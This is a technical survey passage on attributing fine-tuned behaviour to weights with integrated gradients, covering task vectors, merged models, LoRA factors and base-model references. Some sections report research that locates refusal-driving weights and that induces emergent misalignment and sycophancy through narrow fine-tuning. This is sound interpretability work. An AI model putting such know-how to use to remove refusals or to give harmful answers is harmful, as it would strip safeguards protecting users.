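In 2026, Feng and colleagues adapted the method for a network that learns several kinds of image repair in sequence, such as removing rain, haze and snow and brightening dark pictures. The original pretrained network already removes rain, so they fine-tune it to reproduce its input unchanged and use the result as the reference. For the target, they train all of the current network's weights on the new task for 1,000 steps. They then compute the scores to select filters, return the rest to their previous values and train the selected filters for another 150,000 steps.

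The scores therefore cover more than the new task. If θ̃ is the network after the 1,000 steps, θ⁻ the network just before them and θ′ the copying network, then

$$\tilde\theta - \theta' = (\tilde\theta - \theta^{-}) + (\theta^{-} - \theta').$$

Only the first bracket contains what the network learned from the new pictures. The second contains the difference between copying a picture and performing the earlier repairs, which existed before the new task began. With θ⁻ as the reference, the scores would cover only the first bracket.

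This may help explain why the tasks share so many filters. Of the filters selected for the fourth task, 54% had already been selected for earlier tasks. This rose to 88% for the tenth task, although tasks six to ten were all noise removal at different strengths. Feng and colleagues also did not subtract the scores for other tasks, which Xie and colleagues had needed to do to separate blur from noise.

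Feng and colleagues tested the selection by resetting filters to the copying network's values. The table gives the resulting PSNR in dB, with the selected filters first and an equal number of random filters second:

| Share of filters reset | Removing haze | Removing snow | Brightening dark pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.52 | 27.85 | 20.23 |
| 0.1% | 23.15 / 26.95 | 26.34 / 27.75 | 19.29 / 20.76 |
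| 0.5% | 19.40 / 23.72 | 21.20 / 27.23 | 17.13 / 21.83 |
| 1% | 16.10 / 18.79 | 20.19 / 23.73 | 13.16 / 18.01 |
| Unrepaired picture | 15.55 | 18.94 | 9.72 |

Resetting 1% of the filters, chosen by score, removes nearly all of the improvement on haze and most of it on the other two tasks. This is weaker evidence for the attribution than it looks, because Feng and colleagues had trained only the selected filters for 150,000 steps. Most of what the network learned about haze had to be in those filters, whichever ones the method picked.

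Resetting a random 1% of filters also did far more damage than in the 2021 experiments. It lowered performance on haze by 8.7 dB, whereas it had almost no effect on the network that Xie and colleagues tested. The measures differ, but a likely reason is that a network trained to copy its input is further from the target, so its filters fit poorly with the others. Feng and colleagues caution that resetting the filters for one task can harm another.

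Their ablation removed parts of the method one at a time, using a sequence of rain, noise and blur tasks. The full method averaged 35.57 dB over the three tasks, compared with 35.32 without the step that first selects whole layers and 35.18 without the selection of individual filters. LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters, and none of the method's other components, averaged 34.64. These figures suggest that choosing where to train helps a little. None of the variants changed the reference, so the ablation doesn't show whether the copying network was a good reference.

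### Gradient rankings and learned masks in language models

Arora and colleagues compared two ways of ranking the changes between a base language model and its instruction-tuned version. One was Expected Gradients, the random-sampling version of integrated gradients. The other was a learned mask, trained to rank the rows of the weight matrices so that the top k rows, for any k, have as much effect on F as possible. Both methods used the same checkpoints, rows and F.

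Both rankings found rows with a strong influence on the refusal of harmful requests. They differed in how much else changed when Arora and colleagues restored the top rows. Besides IFEval and MMLU, they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.7 | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| 1% restored, Expected Gradients | 47.5 | 76.5 | 67.8 |
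| 1% restored, learned mask | 71.7 | 79.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.5 | 4.0 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 48.6 | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| 2% restored, Expected Gradients | 35.1 | 10.5 | 32.6 |
| 2% restored, learned mask | 46.2 | 28.5 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 11.6 | 5.0 | 29.1 |

In the 8B model, restoring the rows that Expected Gradients ranked highest removed 58% of what instruction tuning had added on IFEval, compared with 6% for the mask's rows. In the 1B model, restoring the rows ranked highest by Expected Gradients also removed most of the gains in mathematics and knowledge. Both methods used the same reference, so it cannot explain the difference, and a suitable reference does not by itself guarantee a selective ranking.

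Neither method used the three benchmarks to compute its scores. The mask had another advantage, though, because its training repeatedly evaluated the kind of model used in the restoring test, with some rows close to their base values and others close to their tuned values. For the 8B model, this training took 300 steps and 9,600 backward passes.

The two methods are closely related mathematically. The mask gives each weight a number mᵢ between 0 and 1 and builds a model with the weights

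$$\theta'_i + m_i(\theta_i - \theta'_i).$$

All weights in a row share the same m. Before training, every row has the same score, so every m has the same value t, and the model lies exactly on the straight line between the two checkpoints. Each step draws a new t at random. Arora and colleagues prove for activations, and the same algebra holds for weights, that with plain gradient descent the expected first update to the scores is proportional to a reweighted form of integrated gradients,

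$$(\theta_i - \theta'_i)\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,\frac{\partial F\big(\theta' + t(\theta-\theta')\big)}{\partial\theta_i}\,dt ,$$

added up over each row, minus the average over all rows. The factor 6t(1 − t) gives the middle of the path one and a half times its usual weight and the two ends none.

Subtracting the average makes the scores sum to zero, so they do not satisfy completeness. It doesn't change the ranking, because every row loses the same amount, but weighting the path unevenly can change it. The language-model experiments used the Adam optimizer instead, with settings that make the first update depend almost entirely on the sign of the gradient. How much a row gains or loses then depends on how often it does better than average along the path, regardless of the size of the difference.

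After the first step the scores differ between rows, and the mask no longer stays on the straight line. Some rows are mostly at their base values while others are mostly at their tuned values, and each row's gradient depends on that mixture. Integrated gradients moves all the rows together, so it never computes gradients for such mixed models. This is probably why its top 1% of rows is less reliable when a researcher restores only those rows, although Arora and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

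### Side effects of narrow fine-tuning

The reference can also be a model that has already been trained beyond pretraining. Arora and colleagues also studied instruction-tuned models that they fine-tuned further on a narrow topic, using the instruction-tuned model as the reference. Such training can change behavior far outside that topic. For example, a model trained on misleading medical advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

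They built datasets of bad medical and financial advice, as well as harmless ones with the same structure. They used one with French prompts and German answers to test whether the model would then also answer English prompts in German. Others taught the model to write in capital letters, like a pirate, or with British spelling. They trained a mask to lower the loss on the fine-tuning data and then kept only the changes to the top rows.

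Keeping 0.1% of the changes recovered nearly all of the improvement on new examples of the training task, but less of the improvement on the training examples. Keeping less than 1% was enough for the behaviour that training targeted. Reproducing the side effects usually required keeping more of the changes, and for some datasets a very small selection kept the intended behaviour with almost no side effects. In other cases the intended behaviour and the side effects were harder to separate. For Qwen 2.5 14B with the medical data, bad answers to medical and unrelated questions appeared together as Arora and colleagues added more rows.

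These rankings are based on the training loss as F, so changes that help with the training task tend to rank higher. A change that mainly produces a side effect may rank low even though it is part of the fine-tuning difference. To find such changes, researchers would have to keep the same reference and choose an F that measures the side effect.

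## The origin of a task vector as the reference

The origin of a task vector is the set of weights from which someone measured the vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, built new models by adding a multiple of a task vector τ to a set of weights θ:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau .$$

If θ is the base model, a coefficient λ of 0 gives the base model and a coefficient of 1 gives the fine-tuned model. For a single fine-tuning run, the origin is therefore the base model, so the scores are the same as in the previous section.

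Using a different coefficient for the task vector changes the target but not the reference. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted task vectors to make models forget tasks. In their largest CLIP model, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on eight image tasks from 64.8% to 94.0%, while subtracting the vectors lowered it from 64.8% to 19.0%. Because the fall of 45.8 points is larger than the rise of 29.2, reversing the signs of the fine-tuned model's scores cannot explain the model made by subtraction.

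A vector can also be added to a model other than its origin. Ilharco and colleagues took task vectors from 427 public checkpoints of T5, a pretrained text model, and tried adding them to T5 models they had already fine-tuned. The best additions raised average accuracy on four tasks from 78.1% to 78.6%. The reference for explaining that gain has to be the fine-tuned model that received the vector, because λ is 0 there. A path from pretrained T5 would also include the changes made by the earlier fine-tuning.

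If fine-tuned models A and B share a base, subtracting A's task vector from B's cancels the base and leaves θ_B − θ_A, a vector whose origin is A.

Scoring two models against zero weights and subtracting the scores isn't enough to explain the change between them. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) point out that the difference describes a change from the first point to zero and then from zero to the second. For F = ab and a move from (2, 2) to (3, 2), subtraction gives a and b a score of 1 each, although b never changed. The direct path gives a score of 2 to a and 0 to b.

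### Scoring weights and scoring whole vectors

A merged model is the base plus several task vectors, each with its own coefficient. Integrated gradients can then score the individual weights or the vectors. The score of vector t is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{\tau_t} = \lambda_t \sum_i \tau_{t,i}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\theta' + \alpha(\theta-\theta')\big)}{\partial\theta_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where θ′ is the shared base and θ the merged model. This is the formula for components from the section on zero weights, with task vectors as the components. It is also ordinary integrated gradients with the coefficients as the variables, each going from 0 to λₜ. Both sets of scores add up to F(θ) − F(θ′), but they can tell very different stories.

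Suppose F = ab, the base model is (a, b) = (2, 2), and the task vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The second vector cancels the first one's change to a, so the merged model is (2, 3) and F rises from 4 to 6. Attributing this rise to the weights gives 0 for a and 2 for b, while attributing it to the vectors gives 2.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Restoring a to its base value would change nothing, but removing the first vector would lower F from 6 to 3, which the weight scores alone don't show.

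### Two vectors in one merged model

Now let the vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The merged model is (3, 3), where F is 9. Each vector changes one weight, so the scores of weights and vectors are the same, but the score of the first vector still depends on what happens to the second:

| Treatment of the second vector | Path | Change in F | Score of the first vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent throughout | (2, 2) to (3, 2) | 4 to 6 | 2 |
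| Added along the path | (2, 2) to (3, 3) | 4 to 9 | 2.5 |
| Already in the reference | (2, 3) to (3, 3) | 6 to 9 | 3 |

The first vector raises a by 1. On its own it adds 2 to F, because b is 2, but it adds 3 if b is already 3. The difference of 1 is the vectors' joint effect. The first vector gets none of this effect in the top row, half in the middle row and all of it in the bottom row. In the middle row each vector scores 2.5, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 5.

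The right reference depends on what an engineer wants to measure. The merged model would lose 3 without the first vector, and measuring that loss requires a reference that includes the second vector. Adding the first vector to the base model has an effect of 2. The shared base is the right reference for dividing the whole change among the vectors, but the score it gives, 2.5, is not the effect of adding or removing a vector.

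For two task vectors, averaging over all orders scores the first vector by the average of its effects when added before and after the second. Sun and Sundararajan prove that integrated gradients along the straight line gives the same scores as this method if F is multilinear, meaning that no term raises a variable to a power above one. The two methods still agree if functions of single variables are added to F, but for any other function there is some change in the variables on which they disagree. Neural networks usually fall outside this class, so the methods can give different scores for the same merged model. A researcher can compute both for a small number of vectors. Ilharco and colleagues built a model from every subset of eight image-task vectors, 256 in all, and evaluating F on those models would be enough to average over every order.

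Another option is to report the joint effect separately. Sun and Sundararajan describe how investment analysts do this when they split the difference between a portfolio's return and a benchmark's into one term for the choice of asset classes, one for the choice of assets within each class, and a remainder for the two together. Sun and Sundararajan consider the remainder uninformative and prefer to divide it. For merged models, the remainder seems worth keeping because it measures how much the vectors interfere with or reinforce each other.

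### When task vectors do not interact

Ilharco and colleagues found that CLIP task vectors are typically close to orthogonal (at right angles to each other), with the largest exceptions among tasks that involve reading digits. Orthogonal vectors can still interact, because orthogonality describes only the weights and the joint effect depends on F. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal and have a joint effect of 1.

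*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) defines a condition on the model's outputs, called weight disentanglement. On inputs from task 1, the merged model must produce the same output as the base plus the first vector alone, and likewise for every other task. On inputs from none of the tasks, it must match the base model's output. If this holds for all coefficients up to the ones in use, and F uses only inputs from task 1, then the second vector scores zero and all three treatments in the table give the first vector the same score.

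Weight disentanglement is defined relative to a particular origin. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) includes the base weights in the definition, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the property emerges in pretraining and is absent at random initialization.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from this condition by counting how often adding a second task vector changed a model's predicted class on images from the first vector's task. In a CLIP model, such changes were rare near the base weights and became more common when both vectors' coefficients exceeded 1, so real task vectors come close to meeting the condition only in some regions. With eight vectors, the merged model averaged 71.4% accuracy, up from 48.4% for the base, but reached only 76.5% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models.

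*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports an error close to zero whenever the two coefficients were equal. This is encouraging for integrated gradients, because every point on the straight line from the base to an equally weighted merged model has equal coefficients. But it doesn't settle how to divide the total, because the formula needs the slope of F for each coefficient separately, and errors in the two slopes can cancel in their sum. The reported error also counts only changes in the predicted class, so the logits can interact without affecting it.

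Linear models avoid joint effects. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also fine-tuned linearized networks, whose outputs are the base outputs plus the weight changes times the base gradients. In these networks, a vector adds the same amount to a logit whichever other vectors are present, so it has one score. It may still change the logits on another task's images, which would violate disentanglement. Merging eight of these vectors kept 85.4% of the separate models' accuracy. When they applied the vectors from ordinary fine-tuning to the linearized network, merged accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, which shows that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP was not close to linear.

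### Task vectors as sums of gradients

After any number of epochs of plain full-batch gradient descent, a task vector is −η times the sum of the gradients from those epochs, where η is the learning rate. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* uses this to compare merging with joint training. If the model is fine-tuned separately on each task for one epoch, adding the task vectors with coefficient λ gives exactly the same model as one epoch of joint training on all the tasks with learning rate λη. The scores of individual weights are then identical for the merged and jointly trained models, and only the vector scores can be used to identify which task was responsible.

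From the second epoch on, the merged model and the jointly trained model differ by a term of order η². By then, fine-tuning on each task separately has moved the parameters off the joint training path, so where the loss is curved, the task's gradient differs from its value on that path. Every task vector still starts at the shared base, but the merged model is no longer the one joint training would have produced.

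Since the vector is a sum, the formula above can also be used to score each epoch's contribution to it. In experiments on seven image tasks, the first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient size. Its share of F could be larger or smaller than that, because the score doesn't depend only on size.

*A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) applies the same idea to a single training step. The Adam optimizer combines the current gradient with a decaying average of earlier ones. The paper splits each update into a part from the current gradient, a part from this history and a small numerical remainder. The reference is the model just before the update, and F is the loss on a task the model had already learned. The scores of the parts add up to the change in that loss.

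In one update to the language model OLMo, the initial gradient predicted that the old task's loss would fall by 0.130 nats, but the loss rose by 0.288. The integral assigned +0.310 to the history and −0.022 to the current gradient. This kind of reversal was unusual. In a regular sample of updates to two other models, the initial gradient accounted for most of the increase in 17 of the 19 large rises in old-task loss.

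Their calculation also shows this kind of interaction in a real network. In one of the two exceptions, the loss rose by 0.139, and the initial gradient did not account for 0.041 of that rise. Curvature along the history contributed +0.082 to this remainder, curvature along the current gradient contributed +0.013, and the interaction between them contributed −0.054. Integrated gradients gives each part half of the interaction, as it did for the two task vectors. So the history's score is not the effect of removing the history, which would also change the update and the path. When Ruscio and colleagues reset the history but kept the size of the step, the immediate effect helped the old task in some cases and harmed it in others.

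### Training in stages

Developers often train a base model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate example answers, and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The origin of the DPO stage's task vector is the SFT model. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) uses both this task vector and the difference between the final model and the base model. It leaves out a DPO version of Qwen2.5-7B that was identical to its SFT counterpart to four decimal places. With the SFT model as the reference, scores for such a checkpoint would mostly reflect rounding, so it makes sense to check the size of the difference before computing the scores.

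The totals of successive stages always add up to the whole change, because F at the end of one stage is F at the start of the next:

$$F(\theta_2) - F(\theta_0) = \big[F(\theta_1)-F(\theta_0)\big] + \big[F(\theta_2)-F(\theta_1)\big].$$

The scores of individual weights depend on whether one goes stage by stage. Suppose F = ab, the first stage raises a from 2 to 3, and the second does the same to b:

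| Path | Score of a | Score of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, (2, 2) to (3, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stage 2, (3, 2) to (3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of the stages | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| One straight line, (2, 2) to (3, 3) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The numbers are the same as for the merged model, but here training determines the order. The second stage gets the whole joint effect because it came second. A straight line from the first checkpoint to the last ignores the order and passes through models such as (2.5, 2.5), which lie on neither stage's path. If we divided training into more and more stages, until each was a single update, the sum would become the trajectory score of Zenke and colleagues.

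The SFT model is the better reference for finding what preference training changed, because with the base model the score would also include SFT's changes. The score still applies only to preference training as it ran after SFT, and the same change to b would have added only 2 to the original base model. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that, for language models, testing a single sequence of stages cannot separate a stage's effect from those inherited from earlier stages. Its experiments therefore compare five sequences that all start with SFT but differ in whether DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement-learning stage), or both follow, and in which order. The earlier stages use balanced training data so that, in most cases, the checkpoint before the final stage has no strong preference for either group's values. Such a checkpoint is close to the neutral reference that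 Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, but researchers have to plan for it before training.

A sequence of tasks can also share one origin. Feng and colleagues write that their image-repair network returns to its copying baseline before training on each new task, which would make the tasks like separate vectors from one base. However, their formula for assembling the network inserts the new filters into the model from the previous task, which would make the tasks successive stages. Anyone who wants to score the finished network needs to know which procedure the code follows.

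### Adapters and their factors

For LoRA, the origin seems obvious because removing the adapter leaves the base model. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the update to a weight matrix as a constant times BA, with A starting at random values and B at zero, so the update is zero when training begins. The task vector equals this product in the matrices that have an adapter and is zero everywhere else. If several adapters cover the same matrices, their task vectors change the same weights by design, so the overlap isn't evidence that the tasks rely on the same parts of the model.

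But training adjusts B and A, not the entries of their product, and scoring the factors gives different answers from scoring those entries. Take a base model with parameters (a, b) = (2, 2) and F = ab. Let the adapter have one number p and a pair q = (q₁, q₂), so that it adds pq₁ to a and pq₂ to b. It starts with p = 0 and q = (1, 0) and ends with p = 1 and q = (1, 2). The update is (1, 2), the tuned model is (3, 4), and F rises from 4 to 12.

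| Parameters scored | Reference | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Weights a and b | No update | 3 and 5 |
| Factors p, q₁ and q₂ | Their starting values, 0, 1 and 0 | 5.33, 0 and 2.67 |
| Factors p, q₁ and q₂ | All zero | 4, 1.5 and 2.5 |

Every row adds up to 8 because F has the same value at every reference as at the base model. In the second row, q₁ scores zero because training never moved it, although it carries the entire change to a. In the third row, the two factors, p and the q's, each total 4, for the same reason that the layers of a ReLU network get equal totals when the reference is zero.

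The factors' starting values also change the path through the weights. Halfway along it, p is 0.5 and q is (1, 1), so the update is (0.5, 0.5) instead of half the final update, (0.5, 1). Along this curved path, a and b score 2.67 and 5.33 instead of 3 and 5. Shrinking both factors to zero together keeps the update on the straight line.

Factor scores also depend on how the update is factored. Multiplying B by an invertible matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so the same update has infinitely many pairs of factors, each with its own scores. Scoring the product is therefore better for locating behaviour in the model's weights. Factor scores suit decisions about the adapter itself, such as which parts to delete.

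Cui and colleagues use integrated gradients to choose how much adapter capacity each layer keeps. They state their formula for entries of the weight update, with a zero update as the reference, but their algorithm applies it to P and Q, two factors of the update when it is written as PΛQ. Λ holds one strength for each component. The formula doesn't specify what shrinks along the path. If only the strengths in Λ shrink, P and Q never change and should score zero. If P and Q shrink too, they stop being orthogonal, which the method requires. In tests on two tasks, removing the path variable lowered average accuracy from 58.31% to 57.82%, so the integral seems to help a little, whichever path it follows.

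*ShapLoRA* (2026) scores whole components of an adapter. It switches off random groups of components by setting their strengths to zero, and scores a component by weight times gradient in each resulting model. Averaging over these groups resembles averaging over the cases where the other task vector is present and absent. But each score relies on one gradient, so the averages need not add up to the change in F.

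Researchers who merge adapters also have to be clear about what they add. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) adds each product with its own coefficient,

$$W = W_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i A_i ,$$

so the base model is the shared origin when every coefficient is zero. Adding the factors first, as in (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), would create the extra products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither task vector.

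### Estimating the origin from many fine-tuned models

Public repositories hold many fine-tuned models whose base model nobody recorded. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, studied whether subtracting a reference helps a program recognise what a model was trained on. They used collections of image models that share a pretrained ancestor but were fine-tuned on different classes. Their program multiplies one layer's weight matrix by a set of learned vectors and passes the results to a small network, which predicts the classes in the training data. They changed only the matrix they subtracted first:

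| Subtracted matrix | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.09% | 92.41% | 81.24% | 77.88% |
| Random matrix of the same size as the base | 91.19% | 92.28% | 82.46% | 76.82% |
| Pretrained base | 96.82% | 95.93% | 83.84% | 77.89% |
| Average of the fine-tuned models | 95.36% | 95.47% | 84.80% | 77.84% |
| Learned reference | 97.33% | 96.51% | 85.24% | 79.11% |

Subtracting the base removed nearly two thirds of the errors on ResNets but made almost no difference on DINO, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The learned reference, which starts as the average of the fine-tuned models and is adjusted to improve the predictions, was best in all four cases. It works without the base model but requires knowing which models belong to the same group. Replacing 5% of a group's training models with models from other groups lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points.

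This experiment tests the reference without using integrated gradients. It has no behaviour score F and no path, and it predicts a model's training data instead of dividing a change in behaviour. Shin and colleagues point out that subtracting a fixed matrix only shifts the program's responses by a constant, which the program could in principle learn by itself. When they let it learn such a shift from zero, ResNet accuracy stayed at 91.11%. Subtraction thus makes information already in the weights easier to use, whereas a new reference in integrated gradients changes what the scores mean. The result still supports the view that differences from a shared base carry much of the information about fine-tuning, at least for some image models. Shin and colleagues leave open the question of training in several stages.

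An estimated origin would also change what integrated gradients measures. Suppose the base is (2, 2) and two fine-tuned models are (3, 2) and (3, 4), with an average of (3, 3). For F = ab, the second model's scores for a and b are 3 and 5 when the reference is the base, and 0 and 3 when it is the average. The score for a falls to 0 because both models changed a in the same way. Scores measured from the average show how one model differs from the other fine-tuned models and leave out the changes they all share. The learned reference is even less suitable. Shin and colleagues fitted it one layer at a time to improve predictions about training data, so a network with those weights may not work, and F(θ′) might be meaningless.

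Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) separate shared from unique changes more directly in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*. For each layer, they look for output directions that every task vector in a pool can affect. The part of a vector along those directions is its shared component, and the rest is its unique component. A researcher could keep the base as the reference and score the two components as separate vectors, or add the shared component to the base, use the result as the reference, and score only the unique component. These choices differ by the joint effect of the two components, as with merged vectors.

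Damirchi and colleagues tested the split on editing rather than attribution. Subtracting only the unique component of a toxic-text vector reduced a language model's toxicity by 47% and preserved its general knowledge, while subtracting the whole vector harmed that knowledge. When they merged eight image-task vectors, the split raised average accuracy from 69.0% to 73.6%. This result is less clear because the shared components of the 28 pairs of vectors gave the method extra coefficients to adjust. The split also depends on which vectors are in the pool and on a threshold for how closely directions must agree. Adding one more vector to the pool can move part of a change from shared to unique, which changes a model's scores even though the model is the same.

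## Whether learned behaviour should be localized from the fine-tuning difference

The base model looks like the natural reference for finding where a model learned a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The behaviour is absent from the base model.
2. If the architecture and inputs stay fixed, only weights that changed can cause the difference in behaviour.
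3. The blended models between the two checkpoints still work.
4. Dividing the difference in F among the changed weights therefore locates the behaviour.

The argument is strong if "locates the behaviour" means finding the changes that produced the behaviour in one particular model, but much weaker if it means finding every weight the behaviour depends on, or the best place to alter it.

### Abilities the base model already had

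A base model may have the ability behind a behaviour it never shows. Suppose F = gh measures the behaviour, where h stands for an ability from pretraining and g for a gate that switches it on. In the base model, h is 5 and g is 0, so F is 0. Fine-tuning moves g to 1 and leaves h unchanged, so F rises to 5.

| Reference (g, h) | Score of g | Score of h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
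| Zero weights (0, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The base reference assigns all the credit to g, because fine-tuning only opened the gate. This is correct if the question is what fine-tuning changed. But the weights that produce the behaviour also include h, and of these two references only zero assigns h any credit. Overlooking h matters in practice because resetting g to 0 stops the behaviour but leaves h intact, so later training could bring the behaviour back by moving a single weight.

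Scoring pretraining as a separate stage does not help. If pretraining raised h from 0 to 5 while g stayed at 0, F also stayed at 0, so h scores zero for pretraining. It scores zero for fine-tuning too, although F could not reach 5 without it. To find where pretraining built the ability, a researcher needs a different F, such as the base model's score on a prompt that draws the ability out.

Real models contain something like this gate. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave language models short texts that place seven objects in seven boxes, then asked what one box contains. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. Guessing among the seven objects gives 14%, so the base model already had about three quarters of the fine-tuned models' advantage over guessing. Using the base model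 as the reference leaves out that existing ability and attributes only the 16-point gain to the parameters.

Prakash and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that do the task. Attention heads are components that move information from one position in the text to another. In Llama-7B, 72 heads alone reproduced the full 66%. The same heads reached 72% and 73% in the two fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning had improved the existing circuit. The remaining 9 or 10 points needed more heads. The fine-tuned models' own circuits had 175, which did the same kind of work as the original 72. Llama-7B matched a fine-tuned model's accuracy when it was given that model's outputs for only the heads that fetch the answer. This is one task in one family of models, but fine-tuning clearly strengthened an existing behaviour here rather than creating a new one.

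Later work suggests that the answer depends on the kind of training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine base models and their "thinking" versions, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They built hybrids in which the base model writes the text. When the two models would produce different next tokens (words or word fragments), the hybrid uses the thinking model's activations to select one of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. It then adds a learned vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations.

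The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap in mathematics accuracy for the four thinking models trained with reinforcement learning, while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. They recovered 11% for the four trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to have taught these models when to use reasoning steps they could already perform, while imitation added new ones. The vectors may supply a little of the missing ability themselves, because Venhoff and colleagues fitted them to the thinking models' text, but there are too few vectors to supply much.

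Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, split the work between two models in another way. As a language model reads a prompt, its attention layers store a set of numbers for every token in the KV cache and use them to process later tokens. Loos and Eberle used a LoRA-tuned model to fill the cache and the unmodified base model to generate the answer. They did this for 12 trained behaviours in each of three models.

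Response habits such as always answering in German mostly carried over to the base model when it worked from the tuned model's cache, and dispositions such as sycophancy carried over to a substantial degree. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave them 4.8% of the time with the tuned model's cache and 0.0% on its own. Skills such as extracting records in a fixed format mostly did not carry over. So for habits and dispositions, the tuned weights matter mainly when the model processes its input, and the unchanged weights can generate much of the output. This division was less sharp with full fine-tuning or higher learning rates, where the tuned models relied less on their cache.

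Some cases are intermediate. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that when models learned the identifiers of medical terms, the strongest predictor of how quickly they learned an identifier was whether the pretrained model already had a weak association between it and the term, too weak to appear reliably in its answers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to separate training that teaches something new from training that elicits what a model already had, which would make it possible to test this premise instead of assuming it.

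The amount that fine-tuning adds can differ greatly between similar projects. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) took three models fine-tuned for medicine and removed from each a "tuning vector" representing the shift in its weights from fine-tuning. Average accuracy on medical questions fell from 72.4% to 25.3% for a Llama model, but only from 80.2% to 74.4% for a Qwen model and from 79.3% to 78.9% for a Phi model. With medical accuracy as F, an attribution for the Phi model would divide only 0.4 percentage points among the weights, so the top-ranked weights should not be read as the place where the model stores its medical knowledge.

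The base model can still serve as the reference, but a researcher should first measure F there with more than one prompt. If the base model already had the ability, the researcher should describe the scores as locating a gate.

### What changed weights can explain

The premise that only changed weights can cause a difference is true if everything else is the same, but often it isn't. Arora and colleagues tested their base models with a prompt template that draws out assistant-like answers, so part of the gap they found between base and tuned models comes from the prompt. An attribution has to use identical inputs at θ and θ′. Otherwise F(θ) − F(θ′) includes the effect of the different inputs.

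Fine-tuning a model for classification often adds an output layer that the base model lacks, so the layer's weights have no base values. The reference can use the trained output layer, which then scores zero. It can instead use the layer's random initial values, but part of the total attribution then goes to this layer, whose scores reveal little about the rest of the network. Phrasing the task as text completion avoids the problem because the existing output layer can give the answer.

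Adapters raise a more serious objection. If an engineer puts LoRA updates only in the attention matrices, every other weight scores zero, whatever the behaviour is. The scores are still correct for that model, since nothing outside the adapters changed, but they reflect the engineer's choice as much as the behaviour itself. To test whether the behaviour is tied to those matrices more generally, one could train several adapters on the same data, each in a different part of the network, and compare how well they learn it. If they learn it equally well, its location in any one of them largely reflects where training was allowed to change the weights.

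Results from ordinary training support the same conclusion. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) compares full fine-tuning with BitFit, which trains only the biases. BitFit matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning almost exactly, but copying only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model into the base model gave poor performance. The same skill can therefore end up in different parameters, depending on the training method.

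### Blended models and mixed models

Wang's loss measurements along the line showed that most instruction-tuned language models pass the test of the third premise, at least on ordinary text. The check takes almost no extra computation, because a program that computes the gradients also computes F at every point of the path. Those values are worth plotting before one trusts the scores.

If the models between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights produce nonsense, the scores include credit for breaking the model and then repairing it. The same happens when the path from initialization crosses a loss barrier.

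Even if the line is smooth, the tests of a ranking may fail, because restoring and grafting create mixed models that are not on the line. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that their mixed models sometimes put most of their probability on punctuation or on common tokens such as "the". They suspect that mixing weights leaves the model uncertain, so it falls back on frequent tokens. If F is the probability of a correct name, this uncertainty would look like a loss of knowledge. The logit difference between the correct name and a wrong one should be less affected, because general uncertainty lowers both.

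### When most of the changes are redundant

Suppose the first three premises hold. The scores still might not locate anything if most of the fine-tuning difference is unnecessary. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, made this point forcefully with a method called DARE. It drops each weight's change with probability p and enlarges the remaining changes to compensate:

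$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta'_i + \frac{m_i}{1-p}\,(\theta_i - \theta'_i),$$

where mᵢ is 0 for a dropped change and 1 for a kept one. With p at 0.9, fine-tuned language models performed about as well as before. A mathematics model with 70 billion parameters still did well with 99% of its changes gone. If nine changes in ten can go at random, a list of the most important ones looks arbitrary.

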